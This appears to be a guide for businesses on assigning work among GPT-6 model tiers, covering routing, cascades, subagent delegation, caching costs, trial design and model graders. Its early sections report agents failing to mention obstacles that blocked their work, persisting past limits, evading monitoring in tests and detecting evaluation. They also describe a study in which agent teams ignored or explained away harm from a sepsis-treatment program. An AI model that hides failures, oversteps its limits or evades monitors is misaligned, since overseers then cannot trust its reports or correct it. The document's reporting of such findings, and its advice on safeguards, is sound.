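Kobie reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. An agent that stops at every locked file is of little use, but one trained to persist may also continue when it should stop. If so, the persistence that makes an expensive model worth buying for long jobs can also make it riskier.

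When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, it reported that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. GPT-6 Sol and Luna had improved on their predecessors at reporting obstacles in coding tasks in October, so progress can reverse within weeks. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. A company that uses the 6.2 models in its own software should add similar instructions and test whether they work.

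Greater capability can also make a model harder to supervise. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the safety documentation, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated.

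GPT-6 Astra is still the best choice on much of this evidence, especially compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. But a customer can't infer from a higher tier or a later version number that a model will stay within its limits or report its failures.

### Teams of agents

Some companies divide a job among several agents, for example by having one plan the work and others carry it out. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that behave well alone also behave well in a team. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible on the data provided, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

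The study compared a single agent doing a whole job with a team in which a project manager divided the job among eight programmers, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A stronger model therefore does not reliably reduce the gap, and a good result on one task does not predict a good result on another.

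Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they did notice harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where these behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

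The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document with the system's safety requirements before dividing the work, and then make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it. This raised the team's score on the sepsis task by 32 points. A group chat, three kinds of peer review, reviews that focused on safety, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help.

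The study covers only Claude models and never mixes models within a team, so it can't show what happens when Astra plans a job and Luna carries out the steps. Putting one agent in charge of checking the combined result would still be sensible, and it should probably be a strong model because it has to understand the whole job. However, the safety lead's wide permissions are also a risk, and although it may need to edit every file in the project, it doesn't need the company's bank password.

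### Setting permissions before choosing the tier

Since no tier is reliably safe, a company should decide what the agent can do before it decides which model to use:

1. List every action that the agent's tools and passwords allow, including those the job doesn't need.
2. Mark the actions that nobody can undo, or that someone can undo only by noticing in time.
3. Remove unnecessary access, set limits and decide which actions need a person's approval.
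4. Choose the cheapest tier that does the remaining work well enough with these limits in place.

Suppose the imaginary heating-equipment company wants an agent to read and pay 3,000 invoices a month. Reading an invoice is an easy job for Luna. Paying one takes only slightly more intelligence, but the company may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account. The table shows one way to divide the work.

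| Action | Can the company undo it? | Limit | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract supplier, amount and account number | Yes | No tools or passwords | Luna |
| Compare the invoice with the order and supplier record | Yes | Read-only access | Ordinary program |
| Investigate an invoice that doesn't match | Yes | Can read records and draft a proposal | Sol |
| Email a supplier | No | Clerk approves the message | Sol drafts, clerk sends |
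| Change a supplier's account number | Only before the next payment | Clerk phones the number on file | Clerk |
| Release a payment | Often not | Accounts on file only, with approval above $200 | Ordinary program |

The bank or accounting system should enforce these limits. A sentence in the agent's instructions that forbids payments above $200 is only a warning, and GPT-6 Sol's result on warnings shows that they can have little effect. Splitting the job also protects the company against planted instructions. An instruction planted in an invoice may cause Luna to extract a false account number, but the program will reject the payment because it pays only accounts on file.

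The models cost less than the clerk here. If each invoice uses as many tokens as a document in the earlier extraction example, reading all 3,000 costs about $2 a month on Luna, $39 on Sol and $156 on GPT-6.2 Astra. If 100 invoices don't match and each takes a 40-call session with caching, investigating them costs $104 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $417 on GPT-6.2 Astra. A clerk who approves every payment costs $1,500 a month, at the extraction example's rate of 50 cents per check. A buyer may therefore want to use Astra for the whole job and save on the clerk.

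Whether a 50-cent check is worth it depends on the size of the payment. For a $2,000 payment, it has to prevent the loss of more than one payment in 4,000, and for a $50 payment, more than one in 100. To be reasonably sure that an agent makes fewer than one serious error in 4,000 payments, the company would need about 12,000 trial payments without a serious error, which is four months of invoices. OpenAI's published tests can't replace that trial, because they measure different tasks.

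The company can keep the clerk for the payments where a mistake would be expensive. If 2,400 invoices are below $200, match an order and come from a known supplier with an unchanged account number, the program can pay them automatically. The clerk then approves the other 600, which costs $300 a month. A weekly cap of $500 per supplier on automatic payments would limit the loss if a dishonest supplier got false invoices through.

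To catch hidden failures, a separate program should check every day that the invoices paid, rejected and still waiting add up to the number received, and compare the payments with the bank's records. The agent's own summary can't replace these checks, particularly with the 6.2 models.

The company also has to plan for interruptions. OpenAI monitors Astra-class models for unauthorized behavior and can halt a task, sometimes a legitimate one. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. If someone restarts an agent that stopped halfway through a batch, it could pay some invoices twice. The company can prevent this on any tier by giving each invoice a unique payment reference and having the accounting system refuse duplicates.

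## Ways to send each request to a tier

Routing means deciding which model handles each request or step. In OpenAI's API, the customer's software names a model in every request, so a company has to build its own routing or buy it from someone else. The company can write fixed rules, train a classifier to predict which model will be good enough, try a cheap model first and send the requests it fails to a stronger one, or have a strong model plan the job and assign the steps to other models. It can also use one model throughout and change only the reasoning effort.

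### Fixed rules by job type

The simplest rule assigns each program to one model. At the imaginary heating company, the program that reads invoices always calls Luna and the code-review tool always calls Sol. A rule can also use anything that ordinary software can measure before the call, such as a document's length or language. If Luna makes more mistakes on invoices over 20 pages long, the company can send those to Sol.

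Fixed rules cost nothing to run and add no delay, and anyone can see why a request went to a particular model. They also keep similar requests on the same model, so the requests can share cached instructions.

Rules fail when requests of the same type differ in difficulty. If one invoice in twenty is a bad scan, a rule that sends invoices to Luna sends that one too. Rules are also little help with a chat box where people can type anything, because the messages arrive without a label for the type of job.

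### Classifiers that predict which model will do

A classifier reads the request and predicts, before any model has answered, whether the cheap model's answer will be acceptable. A company could build one in four steps:

1. Collect a few thousand past requests.
2. Run both Luna and Sol on each one and record which answers were acceptable.
3. Train a small model to predict, from the request alone, whether Luna's answer will be acceptable.
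4. Decide how confident the prediction has to be before a request goes to Luna.

A simpler version, called k-nearest-neighbor routing, looks up the past requests most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them.

A classifier makes only one call to a language model per request, and it can handle mixed requests that no fixed rule covers. But it has to choose a tier before there is an answer to check, and a difficult request can look easy. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 documents need Sol, and the classifier sends 80% of those to Sol, along with 10% of the easy documents. Sol then gets 17,000 documents, more than half of which Luna could have handled. If the documents are like those in the extraction example, the total cost is about $275, compared with $1,300 for using Sol for every document. However, Luna still gets 2,000 documents that are too hard for it. The company can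 reduce that number by requiring more confidence in step 4, but then more easy documents go to Sol.

Much of this research goes back to *RouteLLM* (2024), in which Ong and colleagues trained routers on people's votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. In some tests, the routers cut costs by more than half without lowering quality, but later comparisons are less encouraging.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on more than 400,000 recorded results from 33 models and 21 datasets. Most methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. The models had different strengths, so a router could in principle have gained a lot by choosing well. The routers failed mainly because they didn't pick a model that could answer the question when the pool had one. Adding many more models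 helped little.

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 18 routing methods published between 2023 and 2026, and three older, simpler ones, on five benchmarks. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), which summarizes both studies, k-nearest-neighbor routing was competitive with more elaborate systems. The routers had trouble learning which model would get a particular question right. The best routers scored a few points above the best single model, but about 20 points below a perfect router that always picks a model with the right answer.

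Some of those 20 points may be impossible for any router to gain. Researchers calculate the perfect router's score after they know which answers were right, so it includes luck. If two models each guess the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, each gets about 50% right, but at least one is right about 75% of the time. A perfect router would score about 75%, although nobody could have known in advance which guess to trust.

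*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) attributes most of the gap to task type, which seems to conflict with the emphasis on individual questions in *The Routing Plateau*. Neither explanation favors an elaborate classifier, because a fixed rule can capture most of the benefit if task type matters most, and current classifiers aren't good at predicting the effect of a question's details.

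These studies predate GPT-6, so none of them tested Luna, Sol or Astra. They also used pools of models with different strengths, whereas a company choosing among OpenAI's tiers mostly wants to know when a weaker model is good enough. That might be easier for a classifier to predict. Still, the evidence favors starting with fixed rules and adding a classifier only if it beats them on the company's own requests.

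Router vendors advertise moderate savings. *The Pulse*, an industry newsletter from The Pragmatic Engineer, lists Factory Router at 20–25% and Not Diamond at about 30%. Weave's router works inside coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, keeping hard requests on the best models and sending easy ones to open-source models. For comparison, a company that uses GPT-6.2 Astra for everything can cut its bill by 25% with a rule that moves a third of the work to GPT-6.2 Sol, if Sol uses as many tokens as Astra would. A router has to do better than such a rule to justify its fee.

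### ChatGPT's automatic router

The best-known router is the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering. Sam Altman said the next day that the router had been broken for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem less capable than it was.

The headline of Goldman's (2025) Fortune article, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, gives the router too much of the blame. OpenAI also removed several older models from ChatGPT the day it launched GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the biggest complaint in a question-and-answer session with OpenAI was the loss of GPT-4o, previously the default for most users. The backlash is therefore weak evidence that people dislike routing, and it provides little information about how often the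 router chose badly.

OpenAI soon brought back GPT-4o and let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Altman expected most users to want Auto. The Decoder objected that users have to choose a mode themselves whenever the router fails, which may be even more complicated than before.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to the inexpensive Go plan, making GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change as a way to save money. If Gizmodo is right about the motive, the router had been making these users more expensive to serve. Routing costs less than sending every request to the expensive model, but more than sending them all to the cheap one, because each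 request moved up a tier adds to the bill.

Paying users kept the feature, but it became less prominent. In March 2026, OpenAI redesigned the menu around Instant, Thinking and Pro. OpenAI moved automatic switching to a "Configure" menu under the name "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's release note. The setting stayed on for anyone whose last chat had used Auto.

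### Cascades

A cascade tries the cheap model first and passes the job to a more expensive one if a check rejects the answer. Unlike a classifier, it tests the answer itself, so it can catch a request that was harder than it looked.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced an influential cascade in *FrugalGPT* (2023). They trained a small model to score how reliable each answer was, and passed the question to the next model when the score was low. In their best case, the cascade matched GPT-4, then the leading model, at 98% lower cost. *The Routing Plateau* tested cascade methods among others, so savings this large don't show what a company should expect from a new set of models.

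To find out when a cascade pays, let C be the cost of the cheap call, K the cost of the check, D the cost of the expensive call and *a* the acceptance rate. Every request incurs the first two costs, and the rejected share, 1 − *a*, also incurs the third. The cascade is cheaper than sending everything to the expensive model if:

> C + K + (1 − *a*) × D < D

Subtracting D from both sides and rearranging gives:

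> *a* > (C + K) ÷ D

For the document with 5,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, Luna costs 0.065 cents and GPT-6 Sol costs 1.3 cents. The break-even acceptance rate depends almost entirely on the check:

| Check on Luna's answer | Cost of check | Acceptance rate needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| A program checks the totals | free | 5% |
| Luna rereads the document and gives a verdict | 0.056 cents | 9% |
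| Luna does the job again and a program compares the answers | 0.065 cents | 10% |
| Sol rereads the document and gives a verdict | 1.11 cents | 90% |

Sol's verdicts are only 50 tokens long, but its check is still expensive because it has to read the whole document, which accounted for most of the original bill. If Sol accepts 95% of Luna's answers, the cascade costs $1,240 for 100,000 documents, only $60 less than having Sol do the whole job. With a free check and the same acceptance rate, the cascade costs $130.

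Asking Sol to correct a wrong answer in the same call lowers the break-even rate to 58%, because Sol doesn't have to read the document a second time. Even so, the company can't save more than about 10%, however good Luna is. A strong model makes more sense as a checker when the answer is long but quick to check, or when the check needs only part of the source.

Having Luna check itself is cheap, but it may repeat a mistake. For example, two runs on a blurred scan can return the same wrong invoice number. Comparing runs works better for errors that vary from run to run.

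The calculation is different when a clerk checks Luna's answers, because the clerk would often check Sol's too. If each check costs 50 cents and Sol's answers all pass, the cascade saves money only if the clerk accepts about 98% of Luna's answers, since each rejection means paying for a second check. If Sol's answers don't need checking, the cascade can never save money, because checking a Luna answer costs 38 times as much as calling Sol.

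When the check is free and reliable, a classifier saves little compared with a cascade. Suppose again that 10,000 of the 100,000 documents need Sol. A cascade would cost $195, because Luna tries those 10,000 documents first. With a perfect classifier, the bill would be $188.50, which is $6.50 less. When the models are closer in price, a failed first attempt costs relatively more. From GPT-6.2 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, the break-even rate with a free check is 25% if both models use the same number of tokens.

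These rates don't account for wrong answers that pass the check. A rejected request also takes longer because two models process it in turn. The formula assumes that rejected requests cost no more than average on the expensive model. If they need the most reasoning, the cascade saves less.

A cascade is a bad choice for the emails about gas leaks. If Luna misses a leak, the check has to catch it, and a program that could do that reliably would make Luna unnecessary. A cascade is also risky for agents, because a failed first attempt may leave changes behind. A software team can give Sol a separate copy of the code and discard it before Astra starts, but can't undo actions such as sending an email.

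### A strong model that plans and cheaper ones that do the steps

In this method, the strong model reads the task, divides it into steps and writes instructions for other agents (subagents), which may run on cheaper models. The strong model then reads their results, requests more work if necessary and puts the final answer together.

Delegating reading saves the most money. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra is investigating why a boiler fails early and needs facts from 40 warranty reports of 5,000 tokens each. Having Astra read them all would cost $1.60. If Luna instead extracts 300 tokens of facts from each report, its calls cost less than 3 cents in total. Astra's 500-token instruction costs another 2 cents, and having Astra read the results costs about 10 cents. The total is about 14 cents, or 91% less. This also keeps 188,000 tokens out of Astra's context for the rest of the session.

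But Astra's instructions may omit a relevant detail. If the failures all come from one batch of serial numbers and the instructions don't mention serial numbers, Luna may leave them out, and Astra could look for the cause in the wrong place. So Astra needs access to the original reports and a reason to open some of them. As in any team of agents, one agent should be responsible for the combined result.

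According to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra can divide work among parallel subagents but may delegate less than a customer wants. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to delegate if this could save time or improve quality. The suggested instruction doesn't mention cost, so a company that wants cheaper results has to add that goal and specify which model should do which jobs. In its developer guide to GPT-5.6, OpenAI advised telling the model when to use subagents, so that it would be more likely to use the extra tokens only where they improved the result. By October, GPT-6.1 Sol also supported multi-agent work in the API as a beta feature, according to *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family*.

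Early evidence suggests that Astra can direct other models. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI newsletter Latent.Space reported on using more than 20 billion tokens of the model before its release. Astra started, directed and evaluated subagents, some of which ran on other models. The report doesn't say whether using those models saved money. It also doesn't name them, so it can't show that Astra works well with Sol or Luna.

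Delegation can also raise costs. Latent.Space estimated that Astra costs less than $6 an hour, excluding input, based on 33 output tokens a second at $50 per million. It warned that the Ultra setting costs much more because it runs many agents in parallel.

### Spotify's shunt

Spotify's shunt, a plug-in for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, combines delegation with a fixed rule. The Spotify engineer who describes it in *Portal by Spotify cut my Claude Code token usage by 90%* first wrote instructions telling Claude to pass routine work to a cheaper model. Claude could ignore those instructions, so shunt enforces the rule in software.

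When Claude tries to open a file with more than 350 lines, shunt blocks the request and directs Claude to a reading tool that runs on a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in Spotify's examples. The tool returns a short list of facts from the file. Shunt also catches attempts to read a large file through the command line. Claude can still open a particular section directly. A second tool has the cheaper model write predictable code, such as tests that follow an existing pattern, and saves it without Claude reading it.

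In four scenarios on a large Java codebase, delegated reading cut the tokens Claude consumed by about 90% on average. The figure covers only the reading of large files, although the article's title suggests a cut in total usage. It also excludes the cheaper model's tokens and doesn't measure the quality of the finished code. The article promotes Portal, the Spotify product that runs the tools, so an independent test would be more convincing.

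The engineer reports that the cheaper model missed a subtle thread-safety bug, an error that appears when parts of a program run at the same time, although Claude found it in seconds once it had the right context. The summaries also don't give reliable line numbers, so Claude still has to read a section before editing it. The routing instructions exclude debugging, decisions about software structure and safety-critical code.

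Each delegated call usually takes 10 to 30 seconds, which matters if a programmer is waiting. If a 350-line file contains 4,000 tokens, reading it on GPT-6.2 Astra and carrying it through 30 more calls with caching costs about 9 cents, while ten seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour costs 17 cents. A company that copies shunt might therefore want a higher limit for interactive work than for agents that run overnight. Spotify's tool lets users change the limit.

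### What switching models does to the cache

Switching models partway through a session can raise an agent's bill because models don't share caches. According to OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics*, a request can reuse stored text only if it goes to the same model with compatible settings. The new model has to process the whole history, even if the old one processed it a minute earlier.

The table shows what it costs to read a history of 100,000 tokens, based on OpenAI's current prices.

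| Model | Already cached | Fresh, not stored | Fresh and stored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.001 | $0.01 | $0.0125 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.01 | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.04 | $0.80 | $1.00 |

Reading the history for the first time with Luna costs as much as reading it from the cache with Sol. Using Luna for a single step therefore saves money only on output, about a cent per 1,000 tokens.

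Moving one easy step from Astra to Sol costs more than leaving it on Astra. If the step has 1,000 tokens of output, Astra can do it for 8 cents, half for the cached history and half for the output. Sol costs 21 cents because it has to read the history at the full price. If Sol takes over for longer, the first step costs 26 cents, including storage, and each later one costs 2 cents. The total costs are equal after four steps, and Sol saves money from the fifth, ignoring the small amount of text that each step adds.

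Switching from Sol to Astra costs 80 cents just for Astra to read the history, against one cent for staying on Sol. Switching early in a session is better, as is giving Astra a summary instead of the full history. If Sol writes a 5,000-token summary, the handover costs about 10 cents, including Astra's reading, though the summary may omit a detail Astra needs. Subagents avoid most of this expense because they start with only the text they need. When they finish, the planner can continue from its own cache if the cache hasn't expired.

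A router that considers only the next request will often switch models too much. Not Diamond says its router for coding agents takes the cache into account and may stay on an expensive model even when a cheaper one could handle the next step. It is more likely to switch when the history is short or the cache has expired. The approach sounds sensible, but this is the vendor's own description and doesn't show how much the feature saves.

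Switching to or from Fast mode, or changing the list of tools, can also prevent reuse. If an agent's bill rises unexpectedly, a developer can use OpenAI's free diagnostic tool to compare two requests and check whether a change of model was the cause. The model can change by accident, for example when the software switches to a backup model after an error.

### Keeping one model and changing its effort

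Changing the reasoning effort avoids the cost of switching models, as long as the developer adds the new setting at the end of the conversation. An agent on GPT-6.2 Sol could use low effort to collect files, switch to xhigh for a difficult bug and return to low to report the result. OpenAI supports this for standard requests with a single agent, so it may not work in a multi-agent system.

Someone still has to decide when to change the effort setting. A fixed rule could raise it after a test fails twice, which amounts to a cascade within one model. The agent keeps its history, including what it has already tried. But if Sol isn't able to solve the problem, it may just use more tokens on the same wrong idea.

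Effort also has a limited effect on cost. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task in the Intelligence Index fell by a factor of four from max to low effort, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost 80 times as much as Luna's. Lower effort reduces the cost of output but not the cost of reading a document for the first time. In the extraction example, the input alone costs 4 cents per document on GPT-6.2 Astra, three times Sol's total cost. Changing effort therefore suits long sessions that mix easy and hard steps, while separate documents with little shared text are better sent to a cheaper tier.

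OpenAI has taken ChatGPT in a similar direction. TheWinCentral reports that a later version of the menu offered levels such as Instant, Medium, High and Extra High. With an update to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also made quick and slower answers more consistent in tone and behavior. It wanted higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time. This consistency might also avoid some of the complaints that followed the GPT-5 router's launch.

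## Testing the assignment and revising it when models change

All of these methods work better if the company knows how often each tier gets the company's own jobs right. It can learn this from a trial on past work, but not from published tests.

### Running a trial

Suppose the heating company wants to know whether Luna is good enough to read its invoices or whether it should pay for Sol. It could find out in six steps:

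1. Collect real invoices from the past few months, picked at random. Staff who choose by hand tend to remember the strange ones. Known hard cases, such as blurred scans, belong in a separate group with its own pass rate.
2. Decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees an answer. The supplier, date and every amount might have to match an answer key, with a blank wherever the invoice gives no value.
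3. Run every invoice on both models with the same instructions.
4. Compare the pass rates, the full bill (including reasoning, retries and cache writes) and the time taken, especially by the slowest calls.
5. Send a small random share of live work, perhaps 5%, to the new model, with an easy way to switch back.
6. After the switch, have someone check a random sample of finished work every month.

The second step matters most for open-ended work, because a reader may excuse a missing fact when the answer is fluent. For a customer call, someone could list the facts that any acceptable summary must include, such as the fault and the promised repair date. An agent should pass only if it leaves the records in the correct state and its report of what it did is true. People who grade answers by hand shouldn't know which model wrote them.

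The company sends about 3,000 invoices a month to a model, so a 5% share is only 150 invoices. That is too few to measure a small difference in quality, but live work can reveal problems that old invoices can't, such as slow answers at busy hours. An agent that changes records or sends messages should start on a copy of the data and send its messages to a test account.

The monthly sample has to include answers that passed the automatic check, since those contain the errors nobody has noticed. Even if a sample of 100 invoices contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

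### How many jobs a trial needs

Small differences between good models take a lot of jobs to detect. Suppose Luna passes 95% of the time and Sol 97%, and each model gets its own separate set of invoices. The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. If the models are equally good, the trial then has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference, and if the two-point gap is real, it has an 80% chance of detecting it. In the normal distribution, those two requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84:

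> jobs per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.03) ÷ (0.97 − 0.95)² ≈ 1,500

The middle bracket measures how much chance affects the two pass rates. The gap is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of jobs needed.

Running both models on the same invoices usually needs fewer. An invoice that both models get right, or both get wrong, can't show which is better, so only the disagreements matter:

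> jobs ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of jobs on which the models disagree ÷ gap²

Suppose that out of every 100 invoices, both models fail two, only Luna fails three and only Sol fails one. Exactly one model fails on 4% of invoices, so the trial needs about 780. The result would depend on about 31 of them, roughly 23 that only Luna failed and eight that only Sol failed. If the models' failures were unrelated, exactly one model would fail on 7.7% of invoices and the trial would need about 1,500, which is still half the 3,000 needed for two separate samples of 1,500.

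The table assumes that two thirds of the jobs the better model fails also defeat the weaker one.

| Pass rates | Separate samples, jobs per model | Same jobs on both models |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 130 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 | 260 |
| 95% and 97% | 1,500 | 780 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 | 1,300 |

For 780 invoices of the size in the earlier extraction example, the calls to Luna and GPT-6.2 Sol cost about $11 in total. A clerk who spends 30 seconds on each answer key costs $390. The answer keys are worth keeping because the next trial can reuse them.

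These numbers assume that the invoices are independent. If most come from three suppliers with fixed layouts, 780 invoices contain much less information than the formula implies. The company should also fix the number of jobs beforehand, rather than stop as soon as one model looks better. Checking for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

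A difference in accuracy between two models can be too small to measure practically but still large enough to justify paying for the better model. Sol costs only $1,235 more per 100,000 documents. If an unnoticed invoice error costs $10, preventing one error in about 800 documents covers that extra cost. Detecting a difference that small would take about 51,000 documents, even if the models disagreed on only 1% of them, so the company would do better to use Sol without running the test.

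Agent trials need fewer jobs but cost more per job. A 40-call session with caching costs $3.13 more on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6.2 Sol. If a failed session costs $50 in staff time, Astra has to succeed about six percentage points more often to justify its price. If the models disagree on 15% of jobs, detecting a gap that size takes about 300 jobs and $1,560 in model costs, before anyone reviews the results. A company with 100 such sessions a month would need five months to save that much by moving from Astra to Sol. It might reasonably try 50 jobs instead, which is enough to detect a 20-point gap but not a six-point one.

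Only emails that report gas leaks count towards the sample size when the company tests whether Luna can find them. If Luna finds all 300 such emails in a sample of past ones, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them. That may still be too many, and a retailer is unlikely to have 300 examples. Staff can write realistic new ones, but they may not think of the odd wording that frightened customers use, so leaving this job on Astra is cheaper than proving that Luna can do it.

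### Signs of a bad assignment

After the trial, logs of daily work can show signs that a job is on the wrong tier, though each sign has more than one possible cause.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Retries are rising | The documents, the instructions or the model version changed | Rerun old jobs that used to pass |
| The cheap model often passes work up | One kind of request is too hard for it | Group the rejected requests and send that kind straight to the stronger model |
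| Answers read well but lack fields | The check tests format, not content | Require a value or "not in document" for every field |
| Simple jobs use long reasoning | Effort is too high, or the instructions conflict | Lower the effort and clarify the instructions |
| Sol passes every check on work that goes to Astra | The company is overpaying, or the check is too easy | Compare a sample from both models by hand |

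Rerunning old jobs helps show whether the work or the model has changed. If Luna still processes last summer's invoices correctly but fails on this week's, a supplier has probably changed its layout. If it fails on both, the cause is more likely to be the instructions, the software or a new model version.

Frequently escalating jobs from Luna to Sol wastes little money when the check is free, but it slows the work down. Escalating from GPT-6.2 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra loses money once Astra has to redo more than three quarters of the jobs.

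If the check accepts blanks, missing fields don't cause retries and are easy to overlook. A change in how often each field is empty is a useful warning. If 2% of invoices lacked an order number in October and 9% lack one in November, someone should open a few of those invoices.

A company can spot the last sign only if it also runs some of Astra's jobs on Sol, because otherwise it can't tell whether Sol would have passed. Repeating one Astra job in 20 on Sol adds a little over 1% to the bill if both models use similar numbers of tokens.

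### Using a model as the grader

Paying a person to grade 400 call summaries, at five minutes each, costs $2,000. GPT-6.2 Astra could grade them, with transcripts of 5,000 tokens each, for about $19, but models make systematic mistakes as graders.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. Padding answers with reworded copies of points already made fooled GPT-4 in 9% of cases and two weaker models in 91%. On math questions, GPT-4 graded wrongly in 14 of 20 cases, but in only three when it had a reference answer for comparison.

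A grader may also prefer answers that resemble its own. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes. The risk is greater here because OpenAI trained Luna, Sol and Astra with similar methods. If Sol and Astra both tend to overlook the same kind of detail, Astra will pass summaries that omit it.

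Both studies used models much older than GPT-6, so the size of these effects has probably changed, but the precautions take little effort. The company can give the grader the list of required facts and ask about each one separately. It can also show the grader each pair of answers in both orders, counting a win only if the verdict stays the same, and use a grader from another supplier. First, people should grade perhaps 200 of the same summaries to find out how often the grader agrees with them, especially on the bad ones.

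A trial needs more summaries if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose 90% of Luna's summaries are good and 95% of Sol's are, and the grader passes 95% of good summaries and 20% of bad ones. It will pass 87.5% of Luna's and 91.3% of Sol's, so the five-point gap shrinks to less than four points. With separate samples, the trial needs about 1,060 summaries per model instead of 430 to detect the gap. More summaries can make up for random mistakes like these, but not for a grader's preference for one model's style.

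### Which jobs each GPT-6 release reopened

Suppose the heating company had divided its jobs among GPT-6 Luna, Sol and Astra on September 22. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said nearly matched GPT-6 Astra in agentic coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of Astra's input and output prices.

Independent tests by Artificial Analysis supported this for coding. At xhigh effort, GPT-6.1 Sol scored a point higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Coding Agent Index and cost less than 15% as much per task. On the Intelligence Index at max effort, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged $0.72 per task, 31% less than GPT-6 Sol, even though it wrote more output tokens. Output prices hadn't changed, so the saving must have come from input, where the price of cached text had halved.

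*OpenAI 发布 GPT-6.1 Sol，性能媲美 Astra、费用仅为 1/5* (杨, 2026) reported similar computer-use figures from OpenAI's launch. On the offline version of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6.1 Sol scored seven points more than GPT-6 Sol at less than half the cost, and 2.1 points less than Astra at about a seventh of the cost. At low effort, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of factual errors was 7.7%, compared with 11.4% for GPT-6 Sol.

After the release of GPT-6.1 Sol, the company should have reconsidered which model did two groups of jobs. The first was Sol's existing work, which the new version would probably do better at no higher price per token. The second was Astra's work in coding and computer use. For example, the company could have had GPT-6.1 Sol try the customer database migration on a copy of the database before paying for Astra. The gas leak emails could stay on Astra.

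Wheatley wrote in SiliconANGLE that GPT-6.1 Sol costs 10 cents per million tokens, about half the price of GPT-6 Astra, which could have misled buyers about the savings. The 10-cent price applies only to cached input, and it is half of GPT-6 Sol's cached-input price and a tenth of Astra's. Fresh input on GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million tokens, so a company that budgeted for 100,000 invoices at the 10-cent rate would have expected to pay $50 for input but been billed $1,000.

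The release of GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 was a reason to reconsider some of the work assigned to Luna and Sol. OpenAI gave reading invoices and entering their details into accounting software as an example of its use. It reported that Terra at medium effort matched GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at a tenth of the price per token. Luna would still be much cheaper for clean invoices, at $65 per 100,000 compared with Terra's $650. Terra makes more sense as a fallback for scans that Luna can't read. If those make up 5% of the invoices, using Terra for them would add about $33 per 100,000 invoices. The company should also have tried Terra in place of Sol for updating customer records through a website, because that job depends on reading screens and Terra costs half as much per token.

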